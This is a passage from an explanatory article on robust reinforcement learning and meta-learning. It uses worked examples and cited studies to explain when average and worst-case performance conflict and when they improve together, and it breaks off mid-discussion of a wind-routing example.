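# Worst-case and average performance in robust reinforcement learning and meta-learning: when they conflict and when they improve together

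## What do average, tail and worst-case performance mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn more numerical reward over time. Engineers usually train such systems in a simulator or on a limited set of practice problems, then use them where the friction, load, weather or customers are different. Robust reinforcement learning prepares a system for the conditions in which it would do worst. Meta-learning trains a system on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. It has a similar problem, because a system that adapts well to most tasks may adapt badly to a few.

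Preparing a policy for the worst conditions often lowers its performance in ordinary ones, so researchers speak of a trade-off between robustness and performance. This loss can have different causes. Two environments may require incompatible behaviour, so that no policy does well in both. The training objective may cover conditions far worse than any that will occur. Or the training procedure may have failed to find a better policy. In some experiments, average and worst-case performance improved together. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly which performance fell and which rose, but researchers use "average" and "worst case" for several different quantities.

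### Policies, returns and environments

The usual mathematical model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for every transition between states, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy, written π, maps what has happened so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state.

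An episode is one run of a policy from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The return is random because the transitions are random and the policy may be too. The expected return, J(π, e), is the average return over this randomness when policy π acts in environment e.

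Each environment is a separate MDP. Designers often describe the possible environments with a few numbers, called environment parameters, such as the mass of a simulated walking robot's torso and the friction of the floor. A probability distribution over these parameters determines how common each environment is. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws the parameters at random during training, and a single policy learns from all the resulting environments. If the robot relies on a camera, the simulator also randomises colours and lighting.

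Meta-learning starts from a similar distribution, but over tasks, and the learner is meant to adapt to each task it meets. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, describe the usual two loops. Each task has a context set and a target set of data. The inner loop adapts the model to the task using the context set. The outer loop measures the adapted model's loss on the target set and updates the parameters that all tasks share to improve the next adaptation. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a widely used method, the shared parameters are a starting point from which a few gradient steps on a few examples should yield a good model. The standard baseline, expected risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean loss over the task distribution.

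In meta-reinforcement learning, the tasks are MDPs. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where the agent runs one or more episodes in a randomly drawn task without being told which task it is. The meta-policy takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards in that task as input, so it can change its behaviour once the history reveals what sort of task this is. The return is averaged over all the episodes, including the early ones in which the agent still knows little about the task. J(π, e) is still the expected value of that return in task e. In supervised meta-learning, a loss replaces the return, and the worst tasks are those with the highest loss.

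### Four measures of one policy

Suppose a designer has a reference environment e₀ (such as a simulator's default settings), a distribution p over environments, and a set U of environments she considers possible. Nominal performance is J(π, e₀), the expected return of policy π in the reference environment. Average performance is the mean of J(π, e) over environments drawn from p. Worst-case performance is the lowest J(π, e) over all e in U. Tail performance is the mean of J(π, e) over a specified worst fraction of environments, such as the worst 10%.

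Average performance in this sense differs from the "average-reward" criterion, which replaces the discounted return with the long-run reward per step. For example, *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) maximises the reward per step under the least favourable transition probabilities. It averages over time steps, not over a distribution of environments, so its objective is worst-case by the definitions above.

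An example with ten equally likely environments and three policies shows how the four measures differ. Policy A fails completely in one environment and succeeds in the other nine, including the reference environment. Policy C has its lowest return in the environment where A fails.

| Policy | Expected returns | Nominal | Average | Mean of worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 in nine, 0 in one | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
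| B | 80 in all ten | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 95 in nine, 85 in one | 95 | 94 | 90 | 85 |

Moving from A to B is a trade-off because the worst case rises by 80 points while the average falls by 10. Moving from A to C is a joint gain, meaning that both the average and the worst case rise relative to a named baseline, here A. But nominal performance falls from 100 to 95, so someone who tested only in the reference environment would record a loss.

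The Pareto frontier is the set of policies for which neither average nor worst-case performance can improve without the other getting worse. If A and B are the only policies available, both are on the frontier, and the designer has to choose between them. If C is also available, neither A nor B is on the frontier. Comparing two trained policies is therefore not enough to show that the environments conflict. If a robust method produces B when C was attainable, something other than a conflict between environments caused its 10-point loss in average return.

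The averages also depend on the assumption that the ten environments are equally likely. If the probability of the environment in which A fails rises from 10% to 20%, A averages 80, the same as B. Above 20%, B has both the higher average and the higher worst case, so choosing between the same two policies no longer involves a trade-off.

### Optimising for the worst case

A robust MDP makes worst-case performance the objective. In place of a single table of transition probabilities the designer specifies an uncertainty set, a collection of tables that are all plausible, and looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

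max over π of [ min over e in U of J(π, e) ]

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits this extension of the MDP to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The uncertainty set can come from data. For example, Grand-Clément's tutorial describes a set that contains every transition table within a confidence interval around the observed transition frequencies. The tutorial also presents the problem as a zero-sum game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, usually called Nature, then picks the least favourable table in the set. With an arbitrary set, computing even a fixed policy's worst-case return can be intractable, so researchers usually assume a "rectangular" set, in which Nature chooses the transitions out of each state independently of the other states.

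One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how a robust policy hedges and how much it gains from adaptation. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0. Both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to the good state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a policy that always takes the first action earns 4.74 in one model and 0 in the other. Among policies that ignore history, the one with the best worst case tosses a fair coin at every visit to the start and earns 2.37 in both models. A policy that tosses the coin only on the first visit, then keeps repeating that action if it led to the good state or switches to the other if it did not, earns 4.29 in both.

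If the two models are equally likely, always taking the first action and always tossing a coin have the same average, 2.37. The adaptive policy does better than both, on average and in the worst case, and scores only 0.45 less than a policy that already knew the right action. Hedging by tossing a coin lowered performance so much because the policy could not use what it had seen. This limit comes from the class of policies considered and would disappear if the designer allowed memory, which a meta-policy has.

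### The tail as a reweighted average

Worst-case performance depends only on the worst environment, however rare it is. Greenberg and colleagues point out that a terrible worst case is unavoidable in some problems, such as a medical treatment in which some deaths cannot be prevented. Maximising the minimum may then give no useful guidance. Tail performance, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is a less extreme measure that takes the mean result over the worst share b of cases, where b lies between 0 and 1.

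CVaR has a second description that ties it to robustness. Let environment i have probability pᵢ and expected return Jᵢ. Now let an adversary replace the probabilities with new ones, qᵢ, which must sum to 1 and obey one restriction: no environment may become more than 1/b times as likely as it was. Then

mean of the worst share b = min over q of Σ qᵢJᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/b and Σ qᵢ = 1.

The adversary lowers the mean most by giving the worst environment as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities sum to 1. Any other allocation leaves some probability on a better environment while a worse one still has room, and moving that probability to the worse one would lower the mean further. Each environment filled to its cap has probability pᵢ/b, so the total reaches 1 exactly when the original probabilities of the environments used sum to b,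 counting only part of the last environment if it is not filled to its cap. The result is the ordinary mean within the worst share b.

For policy A and the worst 20% (b = 0.2), the cap is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The adversary puts half the probability on the failing environment and half on one that returns 100, so the result is 50, as in the table. At b = 1, the cap equals the original probability, so the adversary cannot reweight and the result is the average, 90. At b = 0.1, the adversary can put all the probability on the failing environment, and the result is the worst case, 0. In general, the measure approaches the worst case as b approaches 0. Policies A and B tie at b = 0.5, where the cap lets the failing environment reach a probability of 20%. For any smaller b, B is the better choice.

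Maximising tail performance is a form of distributionally robust optimisation because the adversary here picks a distribution over environments. Distributionally robust optimisation optimises the expected result under the worst distribution in a set around a reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) applies this approach to MDPs with uncertain parameters and shows how to reduce the problem to a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set.

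A quantile is a different measure of the tail. It shows where the tail begins, but not how low returns fall within it. The percentile criterion maximises a chosen quantile of the expected returns over the plausible models of the transitions. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as the most common robust objective for policies learned from logged data under a Bayesian model of the transitions. Policy A fails completely in one environment out of ten, but its 20% quantile is still 100 because no other environment falls below 100. The mean of the worst 20% includes the failure and is 50.

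Many papers define CVaR as the mean of all results at or below the quantile. This is correct for continuous distributions, which Greenberg and colleagues assume, but it can fail for discrete ones. In the same ten-environment example, every one of A's returns is at or below the quantile of 100, so the formula gives 90, the plain average. The reweighting definition also works for discrete distributions.

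Papers also define α, the level of CVaR, in opposite ways. Greenberg and colleagues use α for the fraction of worst tasks that are averaged, so α = 1 gives the mean and α = 0 the minimum. Wang and colleagues use it for the fraction left out, so α = 0 gives the mean and values near 1 give the worst case. Setting α = 0.1 therefore means averaging over the worst 10% of tasks in Greenberg's notation, but over the worst 90% in Wang's, which is almost the plain average. Writing "the worst 10%" instead of giving α avoids this ambiguity.

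### Three comparisons under one name

Researchers report a "robustness trade-off" for at least three pairs of quantities, and a result about one pair does not carry over to the others.

Another comparison is between nominal and worst-case performance. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor objected that a robust MDP treats the nominal parameters, the designer's best guess, as just one more member of the uncertainty set, although they may well be close to the truth. They therefore maximised a weighted sum of the nominal and worst-case returns, and varied the weight to find the Pareto-efficient policies. A and C do trade off in this comparison, with 5 points of nominal return set against 85 points of worst-case return. The comparison doesn't use a distribution over environments, so it doesn't show how average return changes.

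Another comparison is between the mean of J(π, e) over environments or tasks and its tail. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate it with driving tasks that vary in weather and traffic, where one meta-policy has a higher average return than another but does worse on the dangerous roads. They also give a commercial reason to target the tail, which is that if a tenth of a company's clients report poor results, the rest of the market may stay away whatever the average. A and C do not trade off in this comparison, since C has both the better mean and the better tail. Meta-learning methods that target the single worst task or the worst share of tasks are concerned with this kind of tail performance.

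The mean return can also be compared with the tail of returns across episodes within a single environment. Consider a policy that returns 0 or 200 with equal chance in every environment. J is 100 in every environment, so the worst 20% of environments also have a mean of 100, but the worst 20% of episodes have a mean of 0. Policy A can show the reverse. If its returns involve no chance within an environment, every episode in the reference environment returns 100, and the tail of those episodes does not reveal its failure in other environments. The distinction also affects training. Greenberg and colleagues average several runs of a task to decide whether it belongs to the tail, and if it does, they learn from all its runs, including those with high returns. A method aimed at the tail of returns would keep only the bad runs. Changing the policy also changes the probability of each run, but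 not the probabilities of the tasks.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) linked the tail of returns to model error in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They let an adversary multiply the transition probabilities at every step, provided that the product of the multipliers along any trajectory stays within a budget η. They showed that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the mean cost of the worst 1/η share of trajectories, meaning those with the highest costs. This is the reweighting identity again, with trajectories in place of environments. For the worst 10% the budget is 10, so the adversary can double the probability of each of three successive mishaps, a factor of 8, but not of four, a factor of 16. Grand-Clément adds that the altered probabilities generally have to depend on the whole history, not just the current state, as one would expect, since whether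 a transition completes a bad trajectory depends on the rewards already collected.

The equivalence between tail and worst-case performance holds only for a limited set of changes to the environment. If a policy's average return over the worst 10% of trajectories in the reference environment is X, its expected return is at least X in any environment that makes no trajectory more than ten times as probable. Small changes that persist quickly break this condition. If each of 25 successive transitions becomes 10% more likely, the trajectory becomes 1.1²⁵, or about 10.8, times as probable. In a deterministic simulator, a heavier torso produces trajectories that previously had probability zero, so no finite limit on the probability ratio can include them. If the policy is also deterministic, its returns have no tail to optimise, but it can still fall over when the mass changes.

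## When must a policy give up average return to protect the worst case?

Let A(π) be the average performance of a policy π and W(π) its worst-case performance. Of all the policies available, let π_A be one with the highest average and π_W one with the highest worst case. From these definitions alone it follows that

A(π_A) ≥ A(π_W) and W(π_W) ≥ W(π_A).

A robust policy's average return is at most that of the true average-optimal policy, and its worst-case return is at least as high, provided that both policies come from the same class and the distribution p and the uncertainty set U stay fixed.

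When robust training raises both the average and the worst-case return, the baseline cannot have been on the Pareto frontier. Ordinary training may have stopped at a poor policy, or the baseline may have come from a smaller class than the robust policy, such as policies without memory.

The loss in average return also has an upper limit. If p gives probability only to environments in U, no policy's average can fall below its own worst case, so

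W(π_A) ≤ W(π_W) ≤ A(π_W) ≤ A(π_A).

Moving from π_A to π_W therefore lowers average return by at most A(π_A) − W(π_W). If the only options are policies A and B from the earlier ten-environment example, this limit is 90 − 80 = 10, and average return falls by exactly 10. If π_A returns the same amount in every environment, the two ends of the chain are equal, so π_A is optimal on both measures.

### When one policy is best on both measures

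If one policy is optimal in every environment, it maximises both the worst-case return and every weighted average of the returns, so there is no conflict. For example, if one of a delivery robot's two routes is faster on both dry and wet floors, always taking that route gives the best average time and the best worst-case time.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose policy X returns 10 and 5 in two equally likely environments, and policy Y returns 4 and 6. X has the higher mean (7.5 against 5) and the higher minimum (5 against 4), although Y is better in the second environment.

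*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives a numerical example in which worst-case performance does not conflict with nominal (rather than average) performance. At three levels of uncertainty, the policy that was optimal for the nominal model had worst-case returns of 94.40, 92.21 and 90.04, identical to those of the robust policy for the same uncertainty set. On another uncertainty set, where worst-case returns were lower, robust optimisation helped only a little, raising the worst-case return from 85.46 to 86.62 at the third level.

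### A conflict that remains with full memory

Grand-Clément gives an example in which average and worst-case return conflict even for policies that use the whole history. The agent has two actions, one that collects a prize and ends the task and one that does nothing. In model 1, action 1 collects a prize worth 1. In model 2, action 2 collects a prize worth 4. The discount factor is ½, so each wasted step halves the prize's discounted value. The table also shows average returns when the two models are equally likely.

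| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Random at every step, action 1 with probability 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Action 2, then action 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| Action 1, then action 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Switching after a failed attempt improves both the average and the worst-case return. Action 2 followed by action 1 beats always taking action 2, and action 1 followed by action 2 beats the random policy. But the agent must choose which action to try first. Starting with action 2 gives the highest average of any policy, and starting with action 1 gives the highest worst case. Choosing action 1 first raises the worst case by 0.5 and lowers the average by 0.75, and no amount of memory or training can remove this tradeoff.

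Some losses of average return in the same problem are avoidable. A policy that tries action 1 twice before it switches returns 1 in both models. Its worst case is as good as any policy's, but its average is only 1, while switching at once averages 1.5. The worst-case objective ranks the two policies equally because both have their minimum return, 1, in model 1. Grand-Clément proves that at least one worst-case-optimal policy is also Pareto-optimal across the models. Maximising the sum of the returns among all the worst-case-optimal policies finds such a policy. A solver that accepts any worst-case optimum may give up average return without improving the worst case.

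As with policies A and B, the conflict depends on the probabilities. If model 1 has a probability of 80% or more, starting with action 1 also gives the highest average. The conflict depends on the probabilities for any finite list of models, as long as policies may use memory. A policy with memory can choose between two plans at random at the start and keep to its choice, so its return mixes the two plans' returns in the same proportions in every model. The achievable returns therefore form a convex set. Grand-Clément's results imply that every worst-case-optimal policy then maximises a weighted mean of the returns for some set of weights. A designer who maximises the worst case loses average return only if the probabilities she assigns to the models differ from those weights.

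### Tracing the frontier when only rewards are uncertain

When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor can compute the whole frontier from their weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return, λP(π) + (1 − λ)R(π), with λ between 0 and 1. Every Pareto-efficient policy maximises this sum for some λ, and every policy that maximises it for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto-efficient. Linear programming finds the whole frontier in a finite number of steps, even though λ can take infinitely many values.

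The method first describes a policy by the numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. These numbers obey one linear equation for each state s′:

Σ_a x(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

Here α is the starting distribution. The equation sets visits to s′ equal to starts there plus discounted arrivals. Any non-negative solution corresponds to a policy that takes each action in proportion to x(s, a). The nominal return is Σ r(s, a)x(s, a), which is linear in x.

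Next comes the worst case. Xu and Mannor assume that the rewards in each state lie in a region bounded by linear inequalities, independently of the other states. Nature's choice of the worst rewards is then a linear minimisation problem inside the designer's maximisation problem. Linear programming duality replaces the inner minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, so the two merge into one linear program. The result is easy to see when each reward lies within δ(s, a) of its nominal value. Nature always subtracts the full δ, and the weighted sum becomes

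Σ [r(s, a) − (1 − λ)δ(s, a)] x(s, a).

Each compromise is then the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with a deduction from every reward in proportion to its uncertainty.

Only the objective depends on λ, and it changes linearly, so an optimal solution stays at one corner of the feasible region over a range of λ, then moves to a neighbouring corner. The algorithm, parametric linear programming, starts at λ = 0, calculates the λ at which the current corner stops being optimal, moves to the next corner and repeats until λ = 1. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, although Xu and Mannor say that the method works well in practice.

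Xu and Mannor applied their method to a machine that wears out over time. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it. Running costs rise with wear, and so does the uncertainty about them, so putting more weight on the worst case favours earlier replacement. The policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy had a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, so full protection raised the first and lowered the second by about 12% each. Xu and Mannor then drew the rewards 300 times from a uniform distribution, under which the nominal cost is also the average cost. Policies close to the nominal optimum had a lower mean cost, while more robust policies did better on measures that heavily penalise large deviations.

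### Uncertain transitions and the role of history

This method fails when the transitions are uncertain, because the same policy then has different visit frequencies x in different models. Xu and Mannor give an example where the best compromise depends on how the agent reached its current state.

The process first moves to state s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. From s₃ it always continues to s₅. From s₂ it yields a reward of 10 in the nominal model but continues to s₅ in the worst model. The agent's only decision is in s₅, where it chooses between a safe action that returns 5 and a gamble that returns 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst model.

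Suppose nominal and worst-case returns have equal weight. If the agent reaches s₅ through s₂, the nominal model must be wrong, so only the worst-case return matters and the safe action is better. If it reaches s₅ through s₃, both models remain possible, and the gamble is better because its two returns total 12 (8 + 4), compared with 10 (5 + 5) for the safe action. A policy that follows this rule has a nominal return of 9 and a worst-case return of 4.5. Always gambling gives the same nominal return but a worst-case return of 4. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability, regardless of route, also gives a worst-case return of 4.5 but lowers the nominal return to 8.25.

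The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Xu and Mannor concluded, without proving it, that the general problem may be intractable. Grand-Clément reports that a closely related problem, maximising the equally weighted mean return over just two models with different transitions, is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every instance is very unlikely to exist. If the two models share their transitions and differ only in rewards, the problem reduces to one ordinary MDP with averaged rewards. Because even the average is hard to optimise exactly when transitions differ, a trained baseline may well lie below the frontier, which leaves room to improve both average and worst-case return.

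### The loss from ignoring the worst case

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied the opposite loss, the worst-case return that a designer gives up by optimising for the nominal model alone. Their example has two states and two models. In state 0 the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to state 1 for a reward of −100γ/99. Its next action in state 1 earns a reward of 1. In the nominal model the agent then remains in state 1 and earns 1 at every step, while in the alternative model it returns to state 0 after each reward of 1.

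For any γ above 0.01, the best policy for the nominal model takes an immediate loss to move whenever it is in state 0. In the alternative model, each round trip loses γ/99, for a total loss of γ/(99(1 − γ²)). Staying in state 0 returns 0 in both models, which is the best guaranteed return. The non-robust policy's worst-case return is therefore at least γ/(198(1 − γ)) below the best guarantee. When rewards are at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the gap grows as fast as any gap could as γ approaches 1. Panaganti and Kalathil conclude that a non-robust policy's worst case can be of the same order of magnitude as an arbitrary policy's.

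With the constant at 1/198 and γ = 0.99, the non-robust policy returns 98 in the nominal model and about −0.5 in the alternative. The robust policy gives up 98 points in the nominal model to avoid losing about half a point in the alternative. The non-robust policy therefore has the higher average return unless the alternative model has a probability above 99%. The theorem shows that ignoring the worst case can lead to large losses over long horizons, but its construction is also an extreme case of giving up average return for robustness.

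Memory removes most of this conflict. A policy with memory can move to state 1 once and then stay in state 0 if it returns there. This policy still returns 98 in the nominal model, and in the alternative model it makes one round trip and loses 0.01. A guaranteed return of 0 is still slightly better in the worst case, but the difference has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01.

### What it is worth to identify the environment

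A simpler example shows what the agent gains by identifying its environment. A risky action returns 10 in a normal environment, which occurs with probability 0.9, and 0 in a rare one. A safe action returns 6 in both. A test identifies the environment but reduces the return by c, and the agent then takes the better action.

| Policy | Normal | Rare | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
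| Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Test, then choose | 10 − c | 6 − c | 9.6 − c | 6 − c |

The test beats the risky action on both measures when c is below 0.6, which is the 10% chance that the test changes the decision multiplied by the 6 points gained when it does. Compared with the safe action, the test raises the average when c is below 3.6 but lowers the worst case by c, because the safe action doesn't need the information and so avoids the c points lost by testing. The test therefore dominates both actions only when c is 0, and the safe action stays on the frontier whenever c is positive.

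When c is small, testing still makes the trade much more favourable. Moving from safe to risky gains 3 points of average return for 6 points of worst case, or half a point for each point given up. With c = 0.3, moving from safe to the test gains 3.3 points of average return for 0.3 points of worst case, or 11 for each point given up. When c is between 0.6 and 2.4, the test is a compromise between the safe and risky actions, and neither dominates it. Above 2.4, the agent does better by choosing between safe and risky at random than by testing.

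An agent can often test its environment by attempting the task. Suppose it faces the same environment for n episodes, takes the risky action first and switches to the safe one if it gets 0. In the rare environment it gets 0 in the first episode and 6 in each later one, so its mean return per episode there is 6 − 6/n. With n = 10, the overall average is 9.54 and the worst case is 5.4. As n grows, these figures approach 9.6 and 6, the values for a test that loses no return. These results assume that the first failure doesn't destroy the robot.

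The benefit of memory depends on what the policy observes. Grand-Clément also describes a one-state version of the coin-tossing problem, in which one action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. If the policy cannot observe its rewards, memory doesn't help, and the best worst-case return is 5 at γ = 0.9. If it can observe them, memory raises that return to 9.5.

Now let the uncertainty set also include every intermediate model, in which the actions give rewards t and 1 − t. Grand-Clément shows that a memoryless policy is then worst-case-optimal even when the agent observes its rewards. At t = ½ both actions give the same reward, so learning cannot help, and the best worst case is again 5. But a policy that tries one action at random and then keeps the better one returns ½ + 9 × max(t, 1 − t), which equals 5 at t = ½ and is higher everywhere else. Adaptation raises the average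 here without lowering the worst case, a benefit that comparing only worst cases would miss.

When performance is measured by long-run reward per step, the reward lost while learning which model is true can stop mattering, because a finite number of poor steps does not change a mean over infinitely many. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, define regret as the cumulative shortfall from the best long-run reward in the true model. They prove that a policy is robust-optimal if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps in every model of the uncertainty set. Such a policy achieves the best possible long-run reward in each model, so it maximizes both the worst-case long-run reward and any average of that reward over finitely many models.

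This result has two limits. First, Wang and Si construct a problem in which every policy has regret proportional to the number of steps. To exclude such cases, they assume "weak communication" (roughly, that no action permanently cuts the agent off from better states). Second, the early steps can go badly. In the worst-case model, an ordinary learning algorithm's cumulative shortfall from the guaranteed long-run reward keeps growing because the algorithm has to keep exploring. Wang and Si therefore propose a policy that starts each stage with the best behaviour for the worst-case model and runs a statistical test of that model on the observed transitions. If the test rejects the model, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. This keeps the expected cumulative shortfall below a constant, however long the policy runs.

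Average and worst-case performance can conflict even when a policy gets information without having to explore for it, if that information arrives late. *Optimality and robustness in path-planning under initial uncertainty* (2021) computes a Pareto front of the two, where each point corresponds to a waypoint. A vehicle that has to set off before it knows its destination can head for the most likely one or, to protect the worst case, for a place that is not far from any of them. This early choice matters because adapting later cannot recover the distance already travelled.

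### Adaptation in robot control

Control engineers also choose between one fixed policy for all conditions and a policy that adjusts to the conditions it meets. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes domain randomisation as trading optimality for robustness, and worst-case control as conservative for a similar reason. The adaptive alternatives it reviews include an environment encoder, which turns onboard sensor readings into a compact description of the surroundings for the policy to use.

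A fixed policy can lose accuracy when it is trained on too wide a range of conditions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three ranges of randomisation in training a humanoid robot's controller. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the reference range, 0.27 m/s with a wider one and 0.35 m/s with a narrower one. The paper attributes the wider range's higher error to conservative behaviour. But the narrow range gave the largest error, so more variation in training does not always reduce accuracy. The experiment did not test whether adaptation would recover the accuracy lost with the wider range.

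*Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) compared informed and uninformed policies more directly, using a simulated nonlinear system with two unknown parameters. It trained one policy with access to the true parameters and one without, then mapped the performance of both over a grid of 380 parameter combinations. Training a robust policy by domain randomisation was difficult without the parameters, but access to them did not guarantee good performance everywhere on the grid.

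This informed policy knew the parameters, as if it had a free and perfect version of the test in the earlier example. It could have ignored them and copied any fixed policy, so the best informed policy does at least as well as the best fixed one at every point of the grid. Where the trained policy still did badly, either the system was hard to control with any policy or training had failed to find a good one. The paper warns that performance may fall further when a recurrent network has to infer the parameters from experience, as it would on a real machine. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes the same difficulty. Designers can give a policy the hidden parameters during training in a simulator, but after deployment the system has to identify them while acting.

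Another approach is to identify the robot's dynamics outside the episode. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) first trains a walking policy and a model of the robot's dynamics in simulation. It then uses data from the real robot to adapt the policy through the learned model, including to physical changes outside the original training range. The adapted policy no longer has to suit every robot in that range. However, while the data is being collected, the robot is controlled by a policy not yet suited to the new conditions. If a fall during that period can damage the robot, the worst-case return should include that damage.

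## How much of the loss comes from an overly pessimistic objective?

So far the uncertainty set U has contained only environments that can really occur. Designers rarely know that set, and many optimise over a larger one, V, because it is safer to assume or easier to compute with. Let π_V be the policy with the best worst case over V, and let A, W, π_A and π_W keep their earlier meanings. The average return that π_V gives up then has two parts:

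A(π_A) − A(π_V) = [A(π_A) − A(π_W)] + [A(π_W) − A(π_V)].

The left bracket is the average performance lost by protecting against environments that can occur, and the right bracket is the further loss from preparing for environments that can't. The right bracket can be negative, since π_V may have a higher average than π_W. But no policy does better than π_W in the worst case over U, so enlarging the set can't improve the worst case among environments that can occur. If both brackets are positive and π_V also does worse than π_W in the worst case over U, pessimism has lowered both average and worst-case performance.

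### How the size and shape of the set matter

Many uncertainty sets are balls, meaning that they contain every transition distribution within some radius r of an estimate. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with an estimated probability of 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, an adversary can move r/2 of the probability to the bad state, so the action's guaranteed value is 90 − 50r. A robust planner will therefore choose a safe action worth 85 instead once r exceeds 0.1. On average, this choice loses 5 points if the estimate was right and gains 5 if the true probability of the good state was 0.8.

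A confidence level can determine the radius of the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a working paper from Imperial College London, builds a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β. The policy with the highest worst-case return over this region achieves at least that return with the same confidence. A higher confidence level enlarges the region and lowers the guaranteed return. This effect accumulates over a long task because the adversary can lower the value of every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of one point per step adds up to 100 points.

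Confidence regions must also be wider if they are to hold jointly across states. With 100 state-action pairs and an independent 95% region for each, the chance that all 100 regions contain the truth is only 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a confidence level of about 99.95% for each region. The combined set then includes a model in which all 100 estimates are badly wrong, each in the most harmful direction.

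That corner of the set is extremely unlikely if the errors are independent. For example, a route might have 100 estimated rewards, each equally likely to be 1 point too high or too low. A set that allows every combination of errors puts the worst case 100 points below the estimate, although the chance of a shortfall of more than 16 points is less than 5%. A rounder set, such as an ellipsoid, would leave out the corner. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, note that, with enough data, ellipsoids around the maximum-likelihood estimate are the smallest confidence sets for the true transitions. But ellipsoids link the errors in different states, which makes planning much harder.

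### Why planners let the adversary choose separately in each state

An uncertainty set V is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition distribution for each state-action pair independently, so that V is the product of sets V(s,a). The rectangular sets described earlier are s-rectangular, meaning the transition distributions for different actions in the same state can be linked, but those for different states cannot.

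Independence makes dynamic programming possible. Let v(s) be the best guaranteed return from state s. For an (s,a)-rectangular set,

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in V(s,a) of ( r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ) ].

The planner starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the result as the new v. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. The adversary solves a separate small problem for each state-action pair instead of choosing one transition table for the whole task at once. If the choices were linked, the worst distribution in one state might rule out the worst one in another, and in that case the minimum in the equation would no longer describe a possible environment.

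Losing even a little of the uncertainty set's structure can make the objective useless. In Grand-Clément's coin-tossing problem, exactly one of two actions leads to the good state, and tossing a coin guarantees 2.37. The uncertainty concerns a single state, so the set is s-rectangular. An (s,a)-rectangular version drops the link between the two actions and allows a model in which both lead to the bad state. Every policy then has a worst case of 0, so the objective can't be used to choose between them. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that s-rectangular sets generally give less conservative solutions. However, the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

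Finding the best policy is NP-hard when the links between states are arbitrary. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still lists rectangularity among the main conditions for efficient solutions, but argues that narrower, non-rectangular sets are worth solving because they use data more efficiently.

### A loss with no gain in return

A delivery vehicle can take an exposed route with two segments. Whichever way the wind blows, it helps on one segment, where the vehicle earns 10, and hinders on the other, where it earns 4, so the route always returns 14. A sheltered route always returns 12.

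A rectangular adversary chooses the wind separately for each segment, so it can make both segments bad. The planner therefore values the exposed route at 4 + 4 = 8 and takes the sheltered route, which loses 2 points both in the worst case and on average. The whole loss comes from the model's assumption that the wind can blow in two directions at once, so neither more training nor a better solver would remove it.

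The same decision can be sensible if the wind may really reverse between segments. Suppose reversals in either direction are equally likely.

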